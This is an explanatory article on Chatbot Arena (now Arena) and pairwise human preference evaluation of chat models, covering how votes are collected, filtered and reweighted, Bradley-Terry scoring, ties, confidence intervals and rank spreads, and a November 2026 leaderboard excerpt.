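# Chatbot Arena and pairwise human preference data as alternatives to automatic benchmarks for chat models

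## Why chat models came to be judged by human votes

Arena is a public website that ranks AI chat models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. A statistical procedure turns the votes into a score for each model. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley opened the site in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and by 22 November 2026 its text-chat leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, according to Arena (2026).

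A chat model is a large language model (a program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it) trained further to answer people's requests in conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on chat models. People who choose between these models or try to build better ones need a way to compare them. They usually use automatic benchmarks, which are tests scored by an answer key, a program or another model instead of a person. Chatbot Arena's developers thought these tests missed much of what people want from a chat model.

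### Requests with no answer key

An answer key works when a question has one right answer or a short list of them, but many everyday requests have neither. One Arena user asked for a list of things to do with his girlfriend in Lille. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, returned fifteen suggestions, including the fine arts museum, the old town and a boat trip on the river. Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, also suggested the museum, along with the Christmas market and the big shopping centres. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that sets out the platform's method, prints both lists and calls them equally helpful. A program could check that the museum exists, but not whether fifteen suggestions are too many for a weekend or whether this couple likes markets. A response to "Improve this letter" is even harder to grade, since the best version depends on who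 is writing and what they want from the recipient.

An older method was to measure how closely the model's text matched a reference answer written by a person, often by counting shared words. This works tolerably for translation, where good versions of a sentence tend to be similar, but two excellent letters may hardly share a phrase. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, describe a general shift in the field from reference-based scores to judgments of preference, which they attribute to the open-ended, subjective nature of the tasks. In *Chatbot Arena*, the post that launched the platform, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) wrote that it is very hard to write a program that grades such answers, so evaluators typically resort to having people compare answers in pairs.

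### Fixed or live questions, known answers or preferences

Chiang and colleagues sort benchmarks in two ways. The questions may be fixed in advance or arrive live, and the scoring may rest on a known answer or on somebody's preference. That gives four kinds of test:

| | Scored against a known answer | Scored by preference |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | MMLU: multiple-choice exam questions | MT-Bench: a set list of open-ended questions, with GPT-4 as the judge |
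| Live questions | Codeforces: new programming problems at each online contest | Chatbot Arena: users' own requests and votes |

Chiang and colleagues classify MT-Bench as a preference benchmark, even though no person expresses a preference in it, because they treat GPT-4's verdict as an approximation of a human one. GPT-4 acts as an LLM judge, a language model that grades an answer or picks the better of two in place of a person. LLM judges are attractive because they can grade thousands of open-ended answers quickly, but evaluators must measure how closely the judges' verdicts match human ones.

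When Chiang and colleagues wrote, most tests still used fixed questions with known answers, partly because such tests are cheap and anyone can run them again. They objected that these tests lack open-ended questions and become less reliable over time.

Contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, is one way a benchmark becomes less reliable over time. Developers train language models on text from all over the web, where people copy, discuss and paraphrase popular benchmarks. A model trained on the test questions may reproduce the answers without being able to solve new problems of the same type. Its score then overstates its ability, and outsiders who cannot inspect the training data have trouble telling by how much.

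Even an uncontaminated test can fail through saturation, which happens when the top models all score close to the maximum. If two models score 97% and 98% on a test of a thousand questions, they differ by only ten questions, and a few mistakes in the answer key could account for the difference. A test that once separated good models from bad ones may then be useless for choosing among the best.

Live questions help prevent contamination, since nobody can train on a question that does not yet exist. Codeforces problems are new for each contest, but they are limited to those with checkable solutions. MT-Bench has open-ended questions, but they are the same every time. Chatbot Arena was an attempt to use questions that are both new and open-ended. However, no one can rerun the test, because the questions and judges are different every day.

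Questions collected live are also not always new. Jung and colleagues examined 135,634 Arena judgments from April to July 2025 and found 205 near-identical versions of one question, how many r's there are in "strawberry". Users like to try this well-known trick question on every model, and a developer could easily prepare for it.

Pairwise comparison does not entirely prevent saturation either. On an easy request, two models of very different ability can give equally good answers. Chiang and colleagues took thirty prompts from each of several topics on the platform and had an LLM judge compare GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat. GPT-4's win rate was 96.7% on requests to program a game in Python, but only 53.3% on movie recommendations and ratings. One of the movie prompts asked which of two films came out first, and both models answered correctly. The sample is small, and using a newer version of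 GPT-4 to judge an older one is not ideal, but the gap between the two topics is too wide for either to explain. If users asked mostly easy questions, strong models would be hard to tell apart, however many votes were cast.

### Choosing between two answers instead of grading one

Chatbot Arena could have asked visitors to grade single answers out of ten instead of choosing between two. Chiang and colleagues decided against this because they saw no practical way to get a large and changing crowd to grade by the same standard.

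Grades can mislead when they come from different people. Suppose Anna is generous and gives an ordinary answer 8, while Ben is strict and gives an excellent one 6. If Anna graded model X and Ben graded model Y, X would score higher, although both of them would have picked Y's answer had they seen the two together. A grade is roughly the quality of the answer plus the leniency of the grader, and the leniency cancels when the same person compares both answers. How much of the scale that person uses does not matter either, since the order of the two answers stays the same. A grader's standard can also drift over the months as models improve, but this affects comparisons much less.

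The tradeoff is that a vote records which answer someone preferred but not by how much, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. The winner may also be a poor answer that was paired with a worse one. Arena's "both are bad" button recovers a little information about quality, but the vote is still essentially relative.

Comparing models in pairs also becomes impractical as their number grows, since 427 models form 90,951 possible pairs, far too many to test each one thoroughly. Zheng and colleagues wrote that a good system based on comparisons should handle a large number of models without enough data on every pair, place a new model after relatively few trials, and produce a single ranking. They borrowed the Elo system from chess, where most players never meet but each has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. Chatbot Arena later changed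 the statistical method but still gave each model a single score.

### The same data as training material

Before Arena, people compared chatbot answers mostly to train models rather than to evaluate them. A developer who wants a model to give answers that people like can collect pairs of answers, record which one people chose in each pair, and use the choices to train a reward model, a second model that reads a request and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until, in most pairs, the answer people chose gets the higher number. In the usual version, the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the reward model's numbers for the two answers. Equal numbers give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as a rises further above b. The developer then trains the chat model to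 write answers that the reward model rates highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Chatbot Arena mainly added openness and a much larger crowd of raters. Chiang and colleagues compared its data with an earlier preference dataset from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The Anthropic dataset had 338,704 conversations from 143 people, an average of well over two thousand each. As of January 2024, the Arena dataset had 243,329 conversations from 90,051 people, an average of fewer than three each. A few frequent raters can learn to apply a common standard, while a large crowd of occasional users makes more varied requests but has almost no shared instructions.

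Human comparisons are used both to train chat models and to rank them, so a bias in raters' judgment can affect both. If raters tend to favor a confident tone, a reward model trained on their choices will give higher scores to confident answers. A chat model trained with those scores will then rank higher in votes from similar people, even if only its tone has changed.

### From Berkeley project to Arena

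Chatbot Arena was created by LMSYS, a research collective of students and faculty, mainly at Berkeley, that had just released its own chat model, Vicuna. To evaluate Vicuna, the group had used GPT-4 both to write the test questions and to grade the answers. Zheng and colleagues wrote that this method offered no way to rate a growing number of models as they came out, so they put nine open models on a website and invited the public to vote on their answers. The first leaderboard appeared on 3 May 2023, after about a week and some 4,700 votes, with Vicuna in first place. The contest was small, but it soon became harder, as models from OpenAI and Anthropic had already joined the voting when the leaderboard was published.

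The group that made voting popular kept using automatic tests and was also an early promoter of LLM judges. Its June 2023 leaderboard, published in LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 8)* (2023), compared models on three measures: a rating based on 42,000 votes, an MT-Bench score given by GPT-4, and an MMLU score.

Chatbot Arena left the LMSYS site for its own in September 2024 and became known as LMArena. LMSYS explained in *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) that the move was meant to give the project more independence. On 17 April 2025 the founders announced a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., as SiliconANGLE reported in *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025). In the announcement LMArena promised to stay neutral and admitted that it had not fully worked out a business model. It now sells an evaluation service, which by June 2026 was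 bringing in revenue at a rate of 100 million dollars a year, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In January 2026 the company shortened its name to Arena, saying the platform had outgrown the "LM", which stood for "language model".

Arena (2026) now lists separate leaderboards for text, images, video, web development, search, documents and agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps). The company also no longer relies only on votes about which answer people prefer. In October 2026 it said it was also measuring factuality and agents' abilities, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The text leaderboard, which descends directly from Chatbot Arena, still uses the original method of comparing two anonymous answers.

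One visitor decides each of these comparisons, and the leaderboard doesn't show who that visitor was or whether another person would have agreed. Two research datasets supply some of this information. In MultiPref, four annotators judge each pair of answers, and their verdicts are kept separate, so researchers can see where they agreed and where they split. PRISM links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it, which lets researchers study whether people of different backgrounds want different things from a chat model and how far a ranking depends on who does the rating.

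## How Chatbot Arena collects votes

Each comparison in Arena is called a battle and begins when a visitor types a request. One user asked for a word game like Hangman that draws a snowman, downloads an English dictionary and has three levels of difficulty. In the answers that Chiang and colleagues print, GPT-4 wrote a working program, while Llama-2-70b-chat described how to build one, including optional sound effects, but supplied no code. A visitor who saw these answers in a battle, labelled only Model A and Model B, could vote at once or keep chatting with both models first.

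### What each step protects against

In the early years, Chatbot Arena offered no ready-made prompts. Chiang and colleagues wanted varied requests, and they thought people would be more willing to take part if they could ask whatever they liked. It also helps that users judge the answers to their own questions. The snowman user knows whether they wanted a finished program or a plan, while a hired rater would have to guess. In November 2026, however, the front page was suggesting tasks, such as creating a landing page, a dashboard or a browser game.

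The platform chooses the two models, so fans of one model can't keep matching it against weak opponents. Visitors can also choose two named models and vote between them in a side-by-side mode, but those votes don't count toward the leaderboard, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Hiding the names keeps visitors from voting on reputation. Someone who pays for ChatGPT, for example, might otherwise favor OpenAI's model.

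If the first answers don't settle the matter, the visitor can keep writing to the same two models before voting. In the snowman battle, a visitor might ask for the complete code and find that Llama-2 can write it after all. Most visitors vote after one exchange. Conversations in Chiang and colleagues' data averaged 1.3 turns. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and found that about 86% followed a single exchange. Arena votes from this period are therefore mostly comparisons of first answers, and provide little evidence of how well a model handles a long conversation.

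Visitors vote by clicking one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, "tie" or "both are bad". Without the last two, visitors with no preference would have to pick a side at random or leave. Chatbot Arena added the "both are bad" button on 29 April 2023, within days of its launch. Across all battles between May 2023 and mid-August 2024, Chen and colleagues counted 18.7% ties and 17.0% "both are bad" votes, so about 64% of votes named a winner.

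The platform reveals the models' names only after the visitor votes, so that the names cannot affect the vote. It does not count votes cast after the names appear. If the visitor stays in the same chat, the platform draws two new models for the next message, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains. Otherwise the visitor would already know which models wrote the next pair of answers.

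### Conversations that give a model away

A visitor can get around the anonymity by asking a model who made it. The early site carried a warning that votes from such conversations would not count, and Chiang and colleagues enforced the rule by removing any conversation that contained a listed model or developer name, such as "GPT", "Claude" or "OpenAI". This filter could discard a harmless question about Claude Monet, and it would miss a model that revealed its identity without using any of the listed words.

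In July 2025 the platform added a language model to detect prompts meant to expose a model's identity. It flagged fewer than 4% of votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Neither filter can detect when a visitor silently recognises a model by its style.

The same update tightened the handling of repeated prompts. Arena keeps only a limited number of votes on each of the most frequent 0.5% of prompts. This removes around 10% of all votes, far more than the identity filter does. Without the limit, a few popular questions could have a large influence on the scores. But the method matches identical prompts, so it would probably let through reworded copies, like many of the "strawberry" questions that Jung and colleagues found.

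Arena also drops the rare battles that pair a model with itself, which can happen when the platform briefly runs the same model through two connections. It removes text-chat requests that asked for an image and, since September 2025, has excluded votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal.

### Choosing which models meet

A battle is less informative when its result is easy to predict. If one model has won 95 of 100 battles against another, one more result adds little, and much less than it would if the two were level after ten battles. Chiang and colleagues arranged more battles between models of similar strength even before they had a formal rule for doing so.

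Their formal rule starts from what they call the win matrix. This is a table with one entry for each pair of models, giving the probability that a visitor prefers one to the other. Every entry is an estimate with a margin of error, which shrinks as votes come in. The rule draws pair *a* with a probability proportional to

√(V / n) − √(V / (n + 1))

where n is the number of votes the pair already has and V is the estimated variance of its results, a measure of how much they scatter. The first term is proportional to the pair's current margin of error, and the second to its margin after one more vote. The difference is the improvement that the next vote should bring. Suppose two pairs have the same variance, but one has 100 votes and the other 400. The formula makes the first pair about eight times as likely to come up next. The second can still appear, because the rule only weights the draw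 and doesn't always pick the pair at the top of the list.

Chiang and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation. They fitted scores to 213,576 real votes, generated artificial votes from those scores, and counted how many they needed under their rule and under a purely random draw.

| Goal | Votes needed with the rule | Votes needed with random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Win matrix to a precision of 0.2 | 4,400 | 6,800 |
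| Model scores to a precision of 0.3 | 16,400 | 17,200 |

The random draw needed 54% more votes to estimate the win matrix, but only 5% more to estimate the scores. (The two rows use different units, so values can be compared only within a row.) The smaller gain is the one that matters for the leaderboard, because it ranks models by score. The gains probably differ because the rule reduces uncertainty about particular pairs, while a model's score combines its results against every opponent. If a pair has few votes, its entry in the win matrix is very uncertain, but this may hardly affect either model's score.

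The simulated voters also behaved exactly as the scoring model assumes, which real voters may not. The formula does not fully describe the live site either, because the operators change the weights as models are added and removed.

### Who votes and what they ask

Three months after launch, the platform had about 53,000 votes on 22 models from 19,000 IP addresses, according to Arena's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release*. The total grew from about 243,000 votes in January 2024 to over 1.5 million votes on more than 100 models by that summer, according to a conference poster by Chiang and colleagues. The text leaderboard now has about six times as many votes as the poster reported.

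In June 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes across its entire site, which includes more than text chat. That is fewer than one vote for every eight conversations, partly because many visitors come just to chat with a model.

Chiang and colleagues' early account of what people ask is still the most detailed, but it may no longer describe the site well. In their data, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. In the votes that Chen and colleagues analysed, most of them from 2024, English had fallen to about 57%, while Chinese accounted for 11% and Russian for 9%. That sample covers only battles between models with fixed versions, and about 6% of its prompts have no identified language, but neither fact seems enough to explain such a large shift.

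To find out what the conversations were about, Chiang and colleagues converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped prompts with similar numbers using a clustering program. They then used GPT-4 Turbo to label each group based on ten of its prompts. This produced 600 topics, including poetry, mathematics and medical questions. The largest held only about 1% of the prompts, which the researchers took as evidence that the prompts were diverse.

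The 1% figure makes the prompts look more evenly spread than they were, because the program split broad subjects into narrow ones. Python basics, Python games, database queries and C++ programs that run several tasks at once were each a separate topic. On the 2024 poster, coding as a whole made up 19% of the votes.

The mix of topics affects how far apart two models appear. GPT-4's win rate over Llama-2-70b-chat was 97% on game programming, 87% on C++ programs, 73% on database queries, 67% on poetry, 58% on travel plans and 53% on films. An LLM judge decided these contests, so visitors might have voted differently. If they had agreed with the judge, an even mix of game and film requests would have given GPT-4 a 75% win rate. None of these figures is the true gap between the models, since each depends on what people ask.

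In November 2025, Arena introduced a separate ranking for expert-level prompts, which it identifies by how specific they are and how much reasoning they need. Only 5.5% of prompts qualified. An older, looser category of hard prompts includes about a third, so most votes are on prompts that Arena does not class as hard.

### Battles inside ordinary chats

The biggest recent change is that Arena now also collects votes from people who did not come to compare models. In its direct mode, a visitor picks one model and talks to it. For years these conversations produced no votes for the leaderboard. In early 2026 Arena began interrupting some of them with a battle and returning the visitor to the chat after the vote, as its help page *Arena Experiments: Battles in Direct* (2026) describes. Since March it has done this in 10% of direct chats, and on 12 May 2026 it began counting the votes.

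In these battles, the visitor is often in the middle of a task, so the two models must respond to an existing conversation rather than an opening question. Arena found that the requests tend to be longer and harder, with more coding and more detailed instructions. These battles partly make up for the weakness of a ranking based mostly on first answers.

The buttons also work differently. Visitors can skip the vote, and Arena discards the skips, so every vote it counts from these battles picks a winner. The data don't record when a visitor finds both answers equally good or equally bad.

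Arena also found two new biases. Visitors favored the answer on the left, perhaps because some wanted to get back to work and clicked the first one they saw. They also favored models from the same company as the model they had been talking to, so someone chatting with Claude would be more likely to choose an answer from another Anthropic model. Arena now estimates both effects and corrects for them when it calculates the scores. The correction can remove the left-hand answer's average advantage, but it can't show which answer a hurried visitor would have chosen after reading both.

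### What researchers can download

Arena has published part of its data, in two main forms. One is a log of votes from 1,799,991 battles between 24 April 2023 and 14 August 2024, without the text of the conversations. LMSYS released it so that others could reproduce the leaderboard. Each entry gives the two models, the vote, the time, the language, the number of turns and the length of the prompt and answers. It also has labels for whether the request involved code or mathematics, whether a model refused, and which of seven signs of difficulty the prompt had, such as a need for specialist knowledge.

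The log also contains a scrambled identifier for each voter, derived from the voter's internet address. Chen and colleagues used these identifiers to check whether the same voters' standards changed over several months. The log has 491,867 identifiers, but the number of people who voted is unknown, because somebody who votes at home and at work may count as two voters, and a whole office may count as one.

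The other form is smaller and includes the prompts and the models' answers. Chiang and colleagues promised to release more than 100,000 votes, and the public can now download one set of about that size and another of about 140,000. The 135,634 judgments that Jung and colleagues examined come from the larger set. Anyone can turn the votes in that set into a leaderboard with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published code for its ranking method.

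Researchers can use the log to recalculate scores or look for odd voting patterns, but they cannot read an answer to see why it won. They can do that with the datasets that include text, though these cover far fewer battles. All of this data dates quickly. GPT-4o became the top-rated model when it was released in May 2024, but it ranked 236th on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. The log can help outsiders check how Arena ranked models in 2024, but it contains no votes on the models people now choose between.

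### A crowd that selects itself

Arena's voters come to the site on their own and choose their own questions. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models. Arena describes a broader group that includes students, developers and everyday users, but does not give their proportions. Free access to expensive models may attract people with real work to do, as well as people who want to see which model is best.

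Some visitors have much more influence than others. In the sample that Chen and colleagues studied, the most active 1% of voter identifiers cast 22% of the votes. The mix of voters also changes over time. Chiang and colleagues saw voting surge whenever they added models or updated the leaderboard, and people who vote on those days probably follow AI more closely than most.

During one such surge in August 2024, around the arrival of a new ChatGPT model, daily battles rose from about 5,800 to 7,500. At the same time, the share of "both are bad" votes jumped by almost nine percentage points, even on pairs of older models that had not changed. A wave of harsher new voters could explain the jump, but the log doesn't show whether that happened.

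The prompts are just as unrepresentative. Some are puzzles meant to test the models, few of which would come up in ordinary use, while some common uses of AI rarely appear. Visitors must agree that the platform may publish their conversations, and Arena advises them to leave out sensitive information, so doctors and lawyers have good reason not to paste in patients' notes or clients' contracts. Businesses that build a model into their own software, for example to sort customer complaints, have little reason to do that work in a public chat window. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that their data might not reflect such professional uses.

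More votes reduce the random error in a score, but they do not correct for any of this. If Arena's visitors ask for more code than other chatbot users do, another nine million votes from the same kind of visitor will favor models that code well just as much. Checking the votes doesn't solve the problem either. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of battles again, and the students mostly agreed with the crowd, but they were reading prompts from the same self-selected visitors.

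## How votes become scores and ranks

A model's win rate in Arena battles depends on its opponents, so ranking models by win rate, the simplest method, can mislead. Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 battles against model B, B wins 60 of 100 against C, and B also wins 160 of 200 against a much weaker model, D. B then has a higher overall win rate than A, 65% to 60%, although users preferred A in most of the battles between the two.

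Differences like this are common on the live site. The platform has often matched models of similar strength, which pulls their win rates toward 50%. Models also join at different times, so GPT-4o was compared with the models of 2024, while a model added today is compared with much stronger ones. A fair ranking has to account for which opponents each model was matched against.

### One score for each model

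Chatbot Arena does this with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each competitor a positive strength, w, and assumes that a competitor's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined:

P(i beats j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

A model of strength 3 would therefore beat a model of strength 2 in three battles out of five. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the strength, s, so that w = e^s. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(s_i) gives the standard form:

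P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_j − s_i))

Developers also use this formula to train reward models. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding the same number to every score does not change any prediction.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The odds that i beats j are w_i / w_j, or e^(s_i − s_j). A beat B by 60 to 40, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and B beat C by the same margin. The odds of A beating C are then 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, so A should win 2.25 / 3.25 of the time, or 69%, even if voters have never compared the two. Arena needs such predictions because it cannot test every pair thoroughly. They depend on one number describing a model against every opponent, which is only roughly true. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports, for example, that votes between versions of the same model are more decisive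 than their scores imply.

To get an Arena score, the platform takes the base-10 logarithm of a model's strength, multiplies it by 400 and adds a constant. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) calls this step purely cosmetic because it only puts the numbers in the same range as chess ratings. In the example, A leads B by 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. B leads C by the same amount, which puts A about 141 points ahead of C.

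| Gap in Arena score | Odds | Expected share of votes for the higher model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 to 1 | 51% |
| 25 | 1.15 to 1 | 54% |
| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The win rate implied by a score gap is an average over all the prompts people submit. In December 2023, the June version of GPT-4 led Llama-2-70b-chat by 84 points, according to *New models & Elo system update* (2023), a post by Chatbot Arena's developers. That gap implies that GPT-4 would win 62% of the votes between them, but when an LLM judged GPT-4 against the same Llama model, the results varied widely by topic.

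### Finding the scores that fit best

Real results are rarely as consistent as those in the example. Suppose A and C also meet 100 times, and A wins 60 battles instead of the 69 that the other results imply. No set of three scores can reproduce all three results, so Arena uses maximum likelihood, which picks the scores that would make the actual votes most probable.

With only A and B, this is simple. If A's chance of winning is p, the probability of a particular sequence of 60 wins and 40 losses is p^60 × (1 − p)^40. That is greatest at p = 0.6, where it is about 7.5 times as large as at p = 0.5. With many models, a computer puts the Bradley-Terry formula in place of each p and adjusts all the scores together. It works with logarithms, looking for the scores that maximize the sum over all votes of

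y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

where y is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost.

In the three-model example, the best fit puts A 47 points above B and B 47 points above C. It predicts that A will beat B 57% of the time and C 63% of the time. Neither figure matches the 60% in the data, but together they give A 120 wins in 200 battles, its actual total. A plain Bradley-Terry fit always matches each model's total number of wins.

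The method can't give a finite score to a model that has won every battle, because raising the score always improves the fit. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a standard remedy, which is to add a small penalty on large scores.

Arena can also include other influences on the vote in the same formula. According to its changelog, this is how it corrects for position and company bias in the battles inserted into ordinary chats. The fit estimates these effects along with the scores, so a model gets less credit for a win that its position helped to produce. Style control, the default since May 2025, works in much the same way for length and formatting.

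### Correcting for uneven sampling

Suppose the platform arranges 1,000 battles between A and C instead of 100, and A again wins 60% of them. A's lead over C drops from 94 points to 74, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The A–C votes now make up most of the sum, so the fit moves closer to their 60% and matches the other two pairs less closely.

Chiang and colleagues correct for this by dividing each vote's term in the sum by the probability of drawing that pair. Each A–C vote then counts a tenth as much as a vote on another pair, and the lead returns to 94 points. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that without such a correction, two platforms with identical voters could publish different rankings just because they chose pairs differently, and collecting more votes would not remove the difference.

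Arena introduced an improved version of this reweighting in July 2025. Arena usually draws public models with equal probability but shows new and leading ones more often, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Chiang and colleagues' method requires every pair of models to have some chance of being matched, so Arena goes too far in promising, in its policy, that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however it sets these probabilities. Arena retires older models, which can then never be matched with newer ones. Reweighting cannot replace the missing votes, so comparisons between such models depend on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

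Reweighting also makes scores less precise, because a few votes on a rare pair can count heavily. Arena reported wider margins of error and more ties after the 2025 change. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) found that Bradley-Terry rankings could be accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models, and that otherwise a new model might look stronger than it was. They got the most consistent results from Glicko, a rating system that also tracks the uncertainty of each rating.

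### Why Chatbot Arena gave up Elo

Many people still call Arena scores Elo ratings, after the chess system that the platform used until December 2023. Elo predicts results with the same curve as Bradley-Terry. The difference is that it updates the ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls how far one game can move a rating.

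Ratings calculated this way depend on the order of the games. Suppose A and B both start at 1,000, K is 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, it rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. The formula now gives A a 55% chance of winning, so A loses 17.5 points when B wins the second game. A finishes at 998.5 and B at 1,001.5. If B had won first, A would have finished ahead. In an extreme case, A could beat B 60 times in a row, lose the next 40 games, and end up hundreds of points behind.

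Giving recent games more weight makes sense in chess, where players improve and decline. A fixed version of a chat model doesn't change, and Chatbot Arena had the full record of votes, so it didn't need to update ratings one game at a time. Its developers had noticed that the Elo ratings varied considerably. They first tried adjusting K, then calculated ratings from 1,000 random orderings of the votes. This gave stable scores, but the margins of error were too wide. They then switched to Bradley-Terry, which uses all the votes at once and ignores their order. Average scores and rankings barely changed, so the main benefit was better estimates of uncertainty.

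Because the new method assumes that a model never changes, the developers began to rate different versions of commercial models separately. They had been pooling votes for the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. After the split, the March version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152, so the March version would be expected to win about 57% of the votes between them. The developers couldn't tell whether users really preferred the March version or whether the voters and the opposing models had changed in the meantime. They put the March version back on the site, and after 1,000 new votes it was still performing well.

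Elo has one advantage over Bradley-Terry, which is that its ratings never settle and so can follow a model whose behavior changes. If a company alters a hosted model without changing its name, a Bradley-Terry score will average over the old and new behavior.

### What happens to ties

The basic formula doesn't account for ties. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *RSI Arena* that Chatbot Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side and treats "both are bad" votes the same way. They used Arena's method to rate models that AI agents had trained. In one round, a reference model from Nvidia won 39 battles against the best-known of these models and lost 18, and another 8 had no winner. Counting those 8 as half-wins gives the Nvidia model 43 wins out of 65, or 66%, and a rating lead of 116 points. Dropping them gives 68% and a lead of 134 points.

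The percentages in the table above are therefore shares of the vote with ties split evenly, so a model's chance of winning outright is lower. Suppose a model's expected share is 54%, and 36% of votes have no winner, as in the early Arena data. The model would win 36% of its battles and lose 28%. Voters can't choose a tie in the battles that Arena inserts into ordinary chats, so the same preferences would give the model a 56% share there. As these battles become more common, gaps between scores could widen slightly even if opinions of the models stay the same.

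Counting a tie as half a win treats it as evidence that two models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubted this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, because two models of very different ability can both answer an easy question well. Using three Arena datasets with about 160,000 battles in total, they predicted each result from the earlier ones. They compared the usual updates in four rating systems with a version that left ratings unchanged after a tie. Ignoring ties in the updates improved prediction accuracy by a relative 0.5% to 3%, depending on the system. Dropping the same number of votes at random gave no such gain.

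Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the difficulty of 3,000 prompts. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts, but barely more common between models with similar ratings. These results suggest that many ties depend more on the question than on the models. However, the gains in accuracy are small, and the researchers tested ratings that are updated after each vote, while Arena fits all its votes together.

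### How certain the scores are

A different sample of voters would have produced slightly different scores, so Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval with each score, written as a margin such as ±5. If Arena repeated its vote collection many times under the same conditions, about 95% of the intervals for a given model should contain the score it would get from unlimited votes.

A hundred votes on one pair of models give only a rough estimate of the gap between them. If model A wins 60 of those votes against model B, it is 70 points ahead, but the margin of error is also about 70 points, so the true gap could be almost zero or as large as 140. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so it takes 400 votes to cut it to 35 points and 10,000 to cut it to 7.

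The bootstrap is one way to calculate an interval. A computer draws votes at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, until it has a new set of the same size, then fits the scores again. It repeats this process many times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This is slow with millions of votes.

A formula is much faster, but the simplest one assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes voters exactly. In that case the margins depend only on H, a measure of how quickly the fit gets worse as the scores move away from their best values. A more robust formula also uses G, which measures how much the actual votes scatter around the predictions:

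variance = H⁻¹ G H⁻¹

Statisticians call this a sandwich estimate because G sits between two copies of H⁻¹. The interval still applies to the best-fitting scores when the Bradley-Terry model is somewhat wrong. Chiang and colleagues compared the sandwich with the bootstrap in a simulation and preferred the sandwich, which gave smaller intervals in large samples. The live leaderboard still used the bootstrap until July 2025, when Arena switched to a sandwich-type formula after checking that it gave very similar intervals to the bootstrap on its data.

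These intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. The standard calculation treats votes as independent, but a few very active visitors cast many of them, and a thousand votes from one person provide less evidence about the crowd than the same number from different people.

### From intervals to ranks

If two models' intervals overlap, their order may be due to chance. For a long time Arena dealt with this by giving each model the rank

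1 + the number of models whose lower bound is above this model's upper bound

A model dropped one place for each rival whose confidence interval lay entirely above its own, so several models could share first place. The rule favored models with few votes, because their wide intervals had high upper bounds.

According to Arena's description of its new method, the leaderboard now lists models in order of score, with no shared ranks, and gives each model a "rank spread". The best rank in the spread comes from the old rule. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper bound is above this model's lower bound. A model would get its best rank if its true score were at the top of its interval and every other model's were at the bottom, and its worst rank in the reverse case.

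If each of 427 models' intervals has a 5% chance of missing the true score, about 21 will miss on average. Chiang and colleagues' original method therefore used wider intervals, designed to contain all the models' true scores at once. This left only a small chance that the rule would rank any model too low.

### The leaderboard in November 2026

The scores below were on Arena's text leaderboard on 22 November 2026. The margins and vote counts come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, which published the same ten scores on 30 November. The labels in brackets are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers. The last column applies Arena's rule to these rounded figures, so some entries might differ if calculated from unrounded ones.

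| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Best possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,527 ± 10 | 4,255 | 1 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1,520 ± 5 | 28,856 | 1 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1,512 ± 8 | 5,611 | 1 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1,512 ± 6 | 17,102 | 1 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1,507 ± 6 | 18,959 | 3 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1,504 ± 4 | 45,277 | 3 |
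| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1,503 ± 3 | 84,109 | 3 |
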